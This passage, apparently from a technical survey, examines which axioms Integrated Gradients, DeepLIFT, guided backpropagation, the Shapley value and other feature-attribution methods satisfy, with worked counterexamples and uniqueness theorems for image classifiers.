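In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1. The output changes half as much as the input, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of the two features, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the subtraction of 1 happens inside the inner ReLU, whose output goes from 0 to 2. The outer ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so the attributions are 2 and −1. IG gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both networks. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LRP also treats the two networks differently.

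They say the failure occurs because finite differences do not obey the chain rule. But their formula has only one intermediate quantity, so the ratios cancel and the rule holds. The problem arises when several features feed into the same neuron. In $f$ both features share the effect of the subtracted 1, whereas in $g$ it falls on $x_1$ alone.

This dependence also makes DeepLIFT violate other axioms. The network $f - g$ outputs 0 for every input, so both features are dummies, yet DeepLIFT gives them attributions of −0.5 and 0.5. If we replace $x_1$ with $2x_1$ in both networks and use the input $(2,2)$, the attributions are −1 and 1, which also violates symmetry preservation.

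### Logits and probabilities

The axioms apply only to the output chosen as $F$. If a function is a weighted sum of others, linearity makes its map the same weighted sum of their maps. A softmax probability is not a weighted sum of the logits, so linearity does not relate its map to the logits' maps.

Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, with logits $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, IG on the cat logit gives $(1,1)$. The probability of cat depends only on the difference between the logits, which is $x_1$. This probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731, and IG on it gives $(0.231, 0)$. The second feature gets half the credit for the cat logit but none for the probability, because it raises both logits equally.

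One might try to avoid this by explaining the difference between the logits. By linearity its map is the difference between the two logit maps, here $(1,0)$, which has the same proportions as the map for the probability. The proportions don't always match, however. Let the difference between the logits be

$$z = 8\min(x_1, \tfrac12) + 8\max(x_2 - \tfrac12, 0).$$

On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the first feature raises $z$ from 0 to 4 in the first half, and the second raises it from 4 to 8 in the second half. IG on $z$ therefore gives $(4,4)$. The probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.982 halfway and 0.9997 at the end, so IG on the probability gives $(0.482, 0.018)$. Each map satisfies every axiom for the function it explains. They differ because a feature that raises the logit when the network is already nearly certain gets full attribution for the logit but very little for the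 probability.

### Sensitivity(a) and paths that turn back

Sensitivity(a) requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. For an image, if changing one pixel changes the score, that pixel must appear on the attribution map. IG satisfies this axiom because every other feature has $x_j - x_j' = 0$ and so gets zero attribution. By completeness, the changed feature then gets the whole difference in output, which is non-zero.

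Plain gradients fail because of saturation, as shown earlier with $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Guided backpropagation fails because it computes a gradient backwards through the network but stops every negative signal that arrives at a ReLU. In the network $f$ with baseline $(3,0)$ and input $(3,1)$, only $x_2$ changes, and the output falls from 2 to 1. IG gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1. In guided backpropagation, the signal arriving at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is −1, so it is blocked and $x_2$ gets zero. A pixel that lowers the score can therefore be missing from the map. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same fault in deconvolutional networks, an older method with a similar rule.

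Blocking negative signals also makes guided backpropagation violate several axioms. A network of two features that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ always outputs 0. At the input $(1,1)$, guided backpropagation passes the positive signal and blocks the negative one, so the attributions are $(1,0)$. This violates completeness, dummy and symmetry preservation. It also violates implementation invariance, because a network without these neurons would receive attributions of $(0,0)$. Linearity fails because $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0 for $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ instead of −1.

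The 2017 paper states that completeness implies sensitivity(a) and applies this to all path methods. Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the statement in 2022. It is true for monotone paths, on which no feature ever moves back, but not for attribution methods in general. The rule that credits everything to the top left pixel is complete and still ignores a change to any other pixel. Nor is it true for all path methods, as the following function shows:

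$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2), \qquad x' = (0,0), \qquad x = (1,0).$$

The output goes from 0 to 1, and only $x_1$ differs between the two points. Now take a path through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$:

1. From $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, $x_2$ rises. The output stays at 0 because $x_1$ is 0.
2. From $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, $x_1$ rises. The output stays at 0 because $1 - x_2$ is 0.
3. From $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, $x_2$ falls back, and the output rises from 0 to 1.

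The attributions are $(0,1)$. They sum to 1, as completeness requires, but all the credit goes to $x_2$, which has the same value at both ends of the path, and none goes to $x_1$, the only feature that changed. On a monotone path, $x_2$ would have stayed at 0, so $x_1$ would have received all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues describe their paths as monotone in the text, but their formal definition omits the condition.

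Paths that turn back occur in practice because researchers sometimes attribute a score to neurons inside the network instead of to pixels. While the photograph brightens steadily along the straight line, a hidden neuron's activation may rise and then fall. The neuron can then receive credit even though its activation is the same for the black image and the photograph.

### Symmetry and units

Two features are interchangeable if swapping their values never changes $F$. Symmetry preservation requires equal attributions for interchangeable features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. On the straight line, two such features are equal at every point, so swapping them leaves the point unchanged and their partial derivatives there are equal. Both features also change by the same amount from baseline to input, so their attributions are equal. A corner path fails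 this axiom because, for $x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, it gives all the credit to the feature that moves last. The Shapley value satisfies the axiom because it averages over both orders.

Few pairs of pixels in a real classifier are interchangeable, because a pixel's effect depends on its neighbours. However, the three colour channels of one pixel are interchangeable if the network starts by averaging them into a grey value. The proof also works for rearrangements of many pixels at once. For example, if a network always gives an image and its mirror image the same score, and a photograph is mirror-symmetric, its IG map against a black baseline is mirror-symmetric too.

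Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when a feature is expressed in other units. Let $T$ replace feature $i$ with $cx_i + d$, where $c \neq 0$. Then

$$A(x, x', F) = A\bigl(T(x),\, T(x'),\, F \circ T^{-1}\bigr).$$

The function $F \circ T^{-1}$ converts the feature back to the old units and then applies $F$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a model that takes Fahrenheit temperatures and is adapted to accept Celsius. In IG, the distance grows by a factor of $c$ while the derivative shrinks by the same factor, and $T$ keeps straight lines straight.

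Image software routinely makes such conversions, for example by rescaling values from 0–255 to 0–1, or by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The axiom applies only if the user converts the baseline too. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes −2, and an array of zeros is a mid-grey image.

The plain gradient fails because the conversion changes the derivative and nothing compensates for that change. If the conversion divides the red channel by a larger number than the blue one, the gradient shifts towards red although the classifier's scores are the same. Some path methods also fail, such as one that uses a corner path and moves the feature with the largest value first. For $x_1x_2$ with input $(0.6, 0.8)$, the second feature moves first and the first gets all the credit. If the first feature's unit is halved, its value becomes 1.2, so it moves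 first and the second feature gets all the credit.

Lundstrom and colleagues point out that some papers print the axiom with $F \circ T$ instead of $F \circ T^{-1}$. No complete method could satisfy that version. For $F(x) = x$, $T(x) = 2x$, baseline 0 and input 1, completeness would require the left side to be 1 and the right side to be 4.

### Where the derivatives do not exist

A network with ReLU or max-pooling layers has kinks, where a partial derivative jumps. The 2017 proof of completeness requires $F$ to be continuous but allows its partial derivatives to be discontinuous on a set of measure zero, which is roughly a set without volume. These conditions are not enough for the proof, because a path also has no volume and can lie entirely within the kinks.

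Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The two features are equal at every point on the straight line. Raising $x_1$ alone raises the maximum, but lowering it alone changes nothing, so the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line and IG is undefined. It is enough for $F$ to be smooth around almost every point of the path, measured by length. A ReLU network's output never jumps, so the remaining kinks do not affect the total.

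Software returns an answer even when IG is undefined. Libraries usually define the derivative of ReLU at 0 as 0. A programmer can write the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as either $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$. On the diagonal, the first gives $(0,1)$ and the second gives $(1,0)$. Both pass the completeness check, but the result depends on the implementation and treats interchangeable features unequally.

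Such ties can occur in photographs. In an overexposed sky, where every pixel is pure white, a convolution produces the same value at neighbouring positions along the whole path from the black baseline to the photograph. A max-pooling layer then takes the maximum of equal values.

One remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus, $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$, a smooth function that approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Both versions of the maximum then give $(1/2, 1/2)$ for every $\alpha$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that IG for the softplus network approaches IG for the original network whenever almost all of the path avoids the kinks. With a large enough $\alpha$, softplus therefore barely changes the attributions where IG was already defined.

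When a path runs close to a kink, the attributions can jump, as they did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of $|x_1 - x_2|$, where moving the input from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1, 0.99)$ reverses the sign of both attributions. They also prove that such jumps cannot happen in a smooth enough network. Suppose no partial derivative exceeds $M$ in size, the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Changing the photograph by a distance $d$ then changes each attribution by at most $(M + L/2)\,d$.

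### From the integral to a sum

In practice IG is computed as a sum over $m$ images. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which develops a variant of IG, notes that linearity, symmetry preservation and implementation invariance hold exactly for any $m$. Dummy and affine scale invariance also do, because each term in the sum satisfies them. Completeness and sensitivity(a) are guaranteed only in the limit as $m$ grows. With $m = 1$ the only image in the sum is the photograph itself, so IG reduces to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, which is zero for the saturated function.

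The usual check is that the total comes within about 5% of the true difference. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 200 steps and a black baseline on ImageNet, which it describes as standard practice. Judging by the gaps Swain and Singhi measured, 200 steps would probably pass the check on Inception-v3.

Individual attributions can still be wrong when their total passes the completeness check, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured the size of these errors in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network of only ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, so the straight line from baseline to input divides into segments on which the gradient is constant. Their algorithm finds the ends of all the segments. Multiplying the gradient on each segment by the distance covered there, and summing the results, gives IG exactly. The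 saturated function has two segments, which contribute $1 \times 1$ and $0 \times 1$.

They compared the exact values with ordinary sums for three networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Even with enough steps for the totals to agree, the attributions were off by 25 to 45% on average. This is the strongest evidence against checking only the totals, though it comes from networks for very small images. The exact method does not work for softmax probabilities or networks with attention layers, because neither is piecewise linear. Swain and Singhi estimate that the method needs about 14,000 gradients per image for large models.

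A better summation rule takes almost no extra computation. Sotoudeh and Thakur got much more accurate results from fewer samples with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. In the running example with ten steps, the trapezoidal rule changes the total from 1.155 to 1.005.

Another approach is to space the steps unevenly. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, began with a photograph for which Inception-v3's probability reached 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and 0.89 at the end. They cut the path into equal intervals, measured the change in probability over each, and allotted steps in proportion to the square root of that change. Bringing the gap down to 0.02 took 2.7 times fewer steps than with even spacing, and bringing it down to 0.005 took 3.6 times fewer.

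These savings apply to the total, and the individual attributions may not benefit as much. The rule puts few steps on the flat stretch, where Miglani and colleagues found that large attributions mostly cancel, so errors in individual attributions there might hardly affect the gap.

A more direct test is to double the number of steps and see whether the attributions change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of Earth-system models, reports the correlation between attributions at $m$ and $2m$ steps alongside the completeness gap. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* applies a similar test to routes through an image classifier. For the vast majority of images, the lists of the most important routes at 64 steps overlapped with those at 512 steps by more than 90%. This kind of test can detect errors that cancel in the total, but stable results don't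 prove that the sum has converged.

The completeness check can also become uninformative. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides a probability among the layers of a transformer and credits each step with the actual change in output across it, instead of using the gradient. The total is therefore exact even with a single step. A version for pixels would still have to divide each step's change among the pixels, and a gap of zero would not show whether that division was right.

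### Averages over several baselines

A user who cannot settle on one baseline can average the attributions over many. A TensorFlow tutorial, for example, averages over a black and a white image. Writing $X'$ for a baseline drawn at random from some distribution, the attribution becomes the expected value of $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, X')$. Lundstrom and colleagues worked out what the axioms mean in this setting. Dummy, linearity, implementation invariance and affine scale invariance carry over directly. The others need new wording:

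- *Completeness.* The attributions sum to $F(x) - \mathbb{E}\,F(X')$, the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines.
- *Sensitivity(a).* If the baselines differ from the input only in feature $i$, and their average output differs from $F(x)$, then feature $i$ gets a non-zero attribution.
- *Symmetry preservation.* Interchangeable features with equal input values get equal attributions if swapping them leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged.

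The proofs apply the ordinary axiom to each baseline, or each pair of mirrored baselines, then average the results. Non-decreasing positivity, an axiom about the sign of attributions, has a similar version.

In the running example, $F = x_1x_2^2$, the grey input $(1/2, 1/2)$ has attributions $(1/24, 1/12)$ against the black baseline and $(-7/24, -7/12)$ against the white one. Their average is $(-1/8, -1/4)$, which sums to $-3/8$. This equals the input's score, 1/8, minus the baselines' average score, 1/2, as the new form of completeness requires. Both features raise the score relative to black, but their averaged attributions are negative because the white baseline scores much higher than the input.

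Sensitivity(a) can fail without the condition on the average output. For $F(x) = x$ and an input of 0.5, the black baseline gives an attribution of 0.5 and the white one gives −0.5, so the average attribution is zero even though the input's output differs from that of each baseline. Averaging over black and white baselines means that black pixels no longer automatically get zero attribution, but in a linear model mid-grey pixels do.

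The condition for symmetry preservation is easy to meet with random-noise baselines if every pixel is drawn independently from the same distribution. It rarely holds when the baselines are training photographs, because pixels at the top tend to show sky and pixels at the bottom tend to show ground.

### Methods against axioms

The table assumes that integrals are exact and that derivatives exist wherever a method needs them. "Can fail" means that whether the axiom holds depends on the path. LRP has several versions with different rules, so its row has an entry only for implementation invariance.

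| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity(a) | Dummy | Linearity | Implementation invariance | Symmetry preservation | Affine scale invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Baseline Shapley | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Corner path in a fixed order | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Path that turns back | yes | can fail | yes | yes | yes | can fail | can fail |
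| Absolute value of IG | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal split among all pixels | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain gradient | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient times distance from baseline | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| DeepLIFT, basic form | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
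| LRP | – | – | – | – | no | – | – |

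## Theorems on which axioms single out one method

IG satisfies all seven axioms, but so does the Shapley value, so the proofs so far give no reason to prefer IG. A uniqueness theorem could provide one, by showing that only one method, or one family of methods, satisfies a given list of axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues made two such claims in 2017:

- Path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance.
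- IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Both claims are false as stated. Later work repaired them by adding axioms, so the case for IG now depends on whether the added axioms make sense for images.

### Friedman's theorem and its setting

The 2017 paper relies on Friedman's cost-sharing theorem for the claim about path methods and does not prove the claim itself. As Lundstrom and colleagues restate it, the theorem applies to smooth cost functions that are zero at zero demand and never fall when demand rises, and to sharing methods that never give anyone a negative share. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an ensemble of monotone path methods, with the same weights for every cost function.

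The claim has to include such averages, because an average of methods that satisfy the four axioms satisfies them too.

Classifiers need negative attributions, however, and once these are allowed, methods that Friedman never had to consider also satisfy the axioms. Take $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, and a path that goes once round the unit square before it heads for the input:

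| Stretch of the path | What moves | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | $x_1$ rises while $x_2 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | $x_2$ rises while $x_1 = 1$ | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) to (0,1) | $x_1$ falls while $x_2 = 1$ | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (0,0) | $x_2$ falls while $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) to (1,0) | $x_1$ rises while $x_2 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | $x_2$ rises while $x_1 = 1$ | 0 | 1 |
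| Total | | −1 | 2 |

The path does not depend on the model, so all four axioms hold. Yet no average of monotone paths can give the attributions $(-1, 2)$ for $x_1x_2$. On a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, neither feature decreases, and the partial derivatives, $x_2$ and $x_1$, are never negative. Every attribution is therefore at least zero, and so is every average. Ten loops instead of one would give $(-10, 11)$, although the two features play identical roles in the function.

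Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the claim in 2022 with a shorter path of the same kind. They found the same mistake in two later papers that also borrowed theorems from cost sharing.

### The repair: non-decreasing positivity

The missing axiom is non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if $F$ never decreases along any monotone path from baseline to input. The looping path violates it. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for continuously differentiable functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. They do not list implementation invariance because they define a method as taking the function $F$ itself as input, not a network that computes it.

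Their proof turns the classifier into a cost function, applies Friedman's theorem, and then turns it back:

1. Shift and flip the features so that the baseline is at zero and no input value is negative. Subtract $F(x')$ so that the function starts at zero.
2. Add a linear function $c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n$. The slopes of $F$ are bounded, so with large enough constants the sum never falls when a feature rises.
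3. By non-decreasing positivity, the method gives no negative attributions for such a sum. Friedman's theorem therefore applies, and it supplies the weights on monotone paths.
4. Remove the linear function again. Dummy and completeness leave only one way to attribute it: feature $i$ gets $c_i$ times the distance it has moved. By linearity, subtracting these amounts leaves the attributions of $F$ as an average over the same paths.

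For example, $F = -x_1x_2$ falls as either feature rises. Adding $x_1 + x_2$ gives a function with slopes $1 - x_2$ and $1 - x_1$, which are never negative on the unit square. IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ for the sum. Subtracting the linear part's attributions, $(1, 1)$, leaves $(-1/2, -1/2)$ for $F$.

The new axiom is hard to object to for pixels, because a map with negative pixels would be misleading if no change from the black image towards the photograph ever lowered the score. Hardly any real classifier meets this condition, but linearity extends the axiom's effect to the classifiers that don't, as in step 4. A critic of the theorem therefore has a stronger case against linearity than against the new axiom.

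Networks with ReLUs are not continuously differentiable, so Lundstrom and colleagues extended the theorem to them. They showed that the kinks, where the network is not differentiable, take up no volume in the region between baseline and input. If a method is defined for such a network and almost none of its paths run along the kinks, it is the same average over the same paths as for smooth functions. To prove this, they approximated the network's partial derivative for one feature from below by polynomials. The network minus the integral of such a polynomial never falls as that feature moves towards its input value, so the feature's attribution for this difference cannot be negative. The feature's attribution for the network is therefore at least as large as its attribution for the integral. Approximating from above gives the opposite bound, and the two bounds converge to the same value.

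For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the condition fails on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ because the whole line lies along the kink $x_1 = x_2$. The two corner paths touch the kink only at their ends, so the theorem covers the Shapley value for this function.

### Can paths that turn back save the 2017 claim?

The counterexample is itself a path method, so allowing paths that turn back might save the 2017 claim. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that the four original axioms hold exactly for averages of path methods, monotone or not, provided the path lengths have an upper limit. Without a limit, the average may not exist. For $x_1x_2$, suppose the path loops round the square 2, 4, 8, … times, alternating in direction, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Each case then contributes about +1 or −1 to the average for $x_1$, so the sum does not converge.

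The conjecture was left open in 2022, and the 2025 account by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn has a theorem only for monotone paths. For smooth networks, a short example shows that the conjecture is false. The example modifies IG for two features by adding the mixed second derivative $\partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ at the centre of the unit square to the attribution of $x_1$ and subtracting it from that of $x_2$. The total does not change, so completeness holds. The correction is linear in $F$, is zero if $F$ ignores either feature, and depends only on the function. The modified method therefore satisfies all four axioms.

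Now apply it to a single softplus neuron,

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\alpha(x_1 + x_2 - 1)}\bigr),$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output rises by exactly 1, which IG splits equally, and the mixed derivative at the centre is $\alpha/4$. The attributions are therefore $1/2 + \alpha/4$ and $1/2 - \alpha/4$, which grow without limit as $\alpha$ increases. The neuron's slopes never exceed 1, so no path of length $\ell$ can give a feature more than $\ell$, and neither can an average of such paths. With $\alpha = 4\ell$ the method exceeds that limit, so it is not an average of paths of bounded length.

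This method has no practical use, and non-decreasing positivity excludes it, but it shows that the claim fails even if paths are allowed to turn back. The example does not settle the conjecture for methods that must also handle every ReLU network, because the second derivative does not exist if a kink passes through the centre.

### What symmetry requires of a path

The other 2017 claim was that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. The idea behind the proof is sound. Suppose one of two interchangeable features is larger than the other on some stretch of the path, and let the function equal $x_ix_j$ on that stretch and be constant before and after it. The function's slope with respect to each feature is the other feature's value, so the smaller feature has the larger slope and gets more credit. For example, on the path $(t, t^2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the attributions for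 $x_1x_2$ are 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found two faults in the 2017 proof. The function it uses has two different values in the same region, which is easy to fix. The proof also considers only a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. Symmetry preservation applies only to features that have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so it doesn't constrain the path for other features. Lerma and Lucas proved that if the path is smooth and strictly monotone, two features that meet this condition must stay equal along the whole path.

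In a photograph with a black baseline, two equally bright pixels must therefore brighten together, but a dim pixel and a bright one may brighten at different rates. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduces a method with curved paths and uses this freedom in a lemma, which states that a path, straight or curved, preserves symmetry as long as interchangeable features stay equal along it.

Lerma and Lucas backed up their objection with a curved path that becomes straight when the features' values are equal. They state that it is always monotone, but it is not. From $(0,0)$ to $(0.1, 1)$, their formula first takes $x_1$ down to about −0.16. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a path without this defect:

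$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\,t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}.$$

Features that move the same distance from baseline to input do so at the same rate, so symmetry holds. Features that move a shorter distance cover most of it early in the path. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, 1/2)$, the path is $(t, \tfrac12 t^{1/4})$ and the attributions are $(2/5, 1/10)$, whereas IG gives $(1/4, 1/4)$.

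A stronger version of the symmetry axiom requires that swapping the values of two interchangeable features, in both the input and the baseline, also swaps their attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed that IG is not the only path method with this property. Their curved path has it too, because the pace of each feature along the path depends only on that feature's own input and baseline values. Lerma and Lucas still recommend the straight line, because it is the simplest path that preserves symmetry and they see no reason to replace it.

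### How affine scale invariance closes the gap

Affine scale invariance excludes these curved paths. If we measure $x_2$ in units half as large, the earlier input $(1, 1/2)$ becomes $(1, 1)$. Both features now have the same value, so symmetry requires them to move together, and the attributions are $(1/4, 1/4)$. Changing the units must not change the attributions, so they must also be $(1/4, 1/4)$ in the old units, but the curved path gave $(2/5, 1/10)$.

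The general proof works the same way. We rescale every feature that changes so that it runs from 0 to 1. By symmetry, these features all move together along the path, which becomes the straight line from baseline to input when we convert back to the original units. Features that don't change stay constant on a monotone path, so they get zero attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. The result covers ReLU networks wherever IG is defined.

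Neither axiom alone singles out one method. A corner path in a fixed order satisfies affine scale invariance but not symmetry preservation, while the curved path satisfies symmetry preservation but not affine scale invariance.

The motivation for affine scale invariance was that image software often rescales pixel values. But such software usually multiplies all the values in a channel by the same number, whereas the proof multiplies each pixel by a different factor, chosen to bring that pixel's value to 1. If every pixel value is multiplied by the same $c$, the exponents in the curved path are all multiplied by $c^2$. This changes the speed along the path but not its shape, so the attributions stay the same. The curved path therefore already has the invariance needed in practice when all channels use the same scale. Excluding it requires that attributions also stay the same when each pixel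 is rescaled by a different factor, which image software rarely does.

The theorem also assumes a single path. If averages over paths are allowed, the Shapley value also satisfies both axioms, as does any mixture of it with IG. On the running example, $x_1x_2^2$, an equal mixture gives $(5/12, 7/12)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction on the grounds that a single path takes little computation, which is a practical advantage but does not make the attributions more correct.

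### Three characterizations that do not assume a path

The 2025 paper gives three more characterizations, which single out IG among all attribution methods that use a baseline. Each uses an axiom that the Shapley value violates.

| Defining axiom | Other axioms needed | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | Smooth and ReLU networks |
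| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy | Smooth networks; ReLU networks too if non-decreasing positivity is added |
| Rule for monomials | Continuity of Taylor approximations | Analytic functions |

### Proportionality

Proportionality requires that when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. In the earlier cubic-cost example, this means charging both customers the same price per unit, whereas the Shapley value charged the smaller customer more per unit. Likewise, if a network's score is the cube of the total brightness of two pixels, the Shapley value gives the dimmer pixel more credit per unit of brightness, even though the score depends only on the total.

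Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Combined with affine scale invariance, it also covers weighted sums, such as a logistic regression on pixels, where it makes each pixel's attribution proportional to its weight times its value. People usually read such a model this way. The axiom does not directly apply to a deep network, in which the effect of one pixel depends on its neighbours.

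The proof starts from a theorem by Friedman and Moulin for non-decreasing cost functions, then adds and removes a linear function as before. Sundararajan and Najmi had claimed a similar result without non-decreasing positivity, arguing that linearity and affine scale invariance reduce any attribution problem to two cost-sharing problems with non-negative shares. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted this argument with a one-feature method that assigns $F(x') - F(x)$, the correct attribution with the wrong sign. This method satisfies both axioms, but its shares are negative whenever the cost rises.

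### Symmetric monotonicity

This axiom concerns credit per unit, meaning a feature's attribution divided by the distance it has moved. Suppose that everywhere between baseline and input, feature $i$ has no more effect on model $F$ than feature $j$ has on model $G$. Then $i$ must not get more credit per unit in $F$ than $j$ gets in $G$:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \le \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j} \ \text{ everywhere} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{A_i(x,x',F)}{x_i - x_i'} \le \frac{A_j(x,x',G)}{x_j - x_j'}.$$

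A feature whose value is the same in the baseline and the input receives zero attribution. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the economist H. Peyton Young used the same principle in 1985 to characterize the Aumann-Shapley method.

In the running example, $F = x_1x_2^2$, the slope for $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which is also the slope of $G = x_2^3/3$ for $x_2$. Since the slopes are equal, the axiom applies in both directions, so $x_1$ must get as much credit in $F$ as $x_2$ gets in $G$. $G$ depends only on $x_2$, so dummy and completeness give $x_2$ the whole rise of 1/3. Therefore $x_1$ gets 1/3 in $F$, as with IG, and completeness leaves 2/3 for $x_2$.

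The full proof repeats this step for every product of powers. Linearity extends the result to polynomials, and the axiom itself extends it to other smooth functions, because some polynomials have slopes just below or just above those of $F$.

Part of the axiom requires that if one network responds more strongly than another to the same pixel at every input, the pixel should not get less credit in that network. This is easy to accept for images, and all averages of monotone paths, including the Shapley value, satisfy it. The other part, which compares different features, singles out IG. Pixels suit this comparison because they share a unit, unlike a patient's age and blood pressure.

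However, the comparison also treats two kinds of dependence alike. In $G$, the effect of $x_2$ grows with its own value, while in $F$, the effect of $x_1$ grows with the value of another feature. The axiom depends only on the size of the slope, not on which feature caused it. Anyone who thinks that features whose effects depend on each other should share the credit, as they do under the Shapley value, has good reason to reject the axiom.

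### The rule for monomials

A monomial is a product of powers, here of the distances from the baseline. Under this rule, each feature's share of a monomial is proportional to that feature's exponent. In the running example with baseline $(0,0)$, the exponents are 1 and 2, so the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme case, $(x_1 - x_1')^{100}(x_2 - x_2')$. The rule gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the total, while the Shapley value gives it half. They call the equal split naive, given the function's structure.

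With a different baseline, one first has to rewrite the function. Take the white baseline $(1,1)$ and the grey input $(1/2, 1/2)$, and let $u = x_1 - 1$ and $v = x_2 - 1$. Then

$$x_1x_2^2 = 1 + u + 2v + 2uv + v^2 + uv^2,$$

and at the input both $u$ and $v$ are $-1/2$. The constant 1 is the score of the baseline, so nobody gets credit for it.

| Term | Value at the input | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
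|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| $2v$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| $2uv$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $v^2$ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $uv^2$ | −1/8 | −1/24 | −1/12 |
| Total | −7/8 | −7/24 | −7/12 |

These are the same attributions that the IG integral gives for this baseline.

The theorem extends from monomials to networks through Taylor polynomials, which approximate a function near the baseline by a sum of monomials. The continuity axiom requires the attributions of these polynomials to approach those of the function itself. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the polynomials converge for every analytic function, but the Taylor series of the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ around zero diverges once $z$ exceeds $\pi$. For a neuron that computes the sigmoid of $10x$, with baseline 0 and input 1, the polynomials don't approach the output, so no complete method, including IG, can satisfy the continuity axiom.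 The characterization therefore holds only for functions whose Taylor series converges all the way from baseline to input.

The rule is also the hardest of the defining axioms to justify for pixels. Exponents depend on how a file stores brightness, and most image formats use a nonlinear scale rather than one proportional to the amount of light. If a file stored $y = x_2^2$ in place of $x_2$, the running example would become $x_1y$, and the split would change from $(1/3, 2/3)$ to $(1/2, 1/2)$. Affine scale invariance does not prevent this change, because it covers only linear changes of scale. The Shapley value is $(1/2, 1/2)$ in both cases.

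Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method. They note that Friedman and Moulin showed that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and they suspect the same may be true of attribution. They think IG's defining axioms indicate the contexts in which it is preferable, and expect that other properties, suited to other contexts, would rule out IG.

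## Counterexamples and impossibility results

Weak dependence is a property that rules out IG. It concerns piecewise linear models, such as networks of ReLUs and linear layers. These models divide the space of possible images into pieces and compute a single linear function on each piece. A method has weak dependence if it gives the same attributions to all images in a piece. The plain gradient has this property because the gradient of a linear function is constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) introduced weak dependence in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* and proved that it is in general incompatible with completeness.

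### Two questions about one score

A function of two features shows the conflict:

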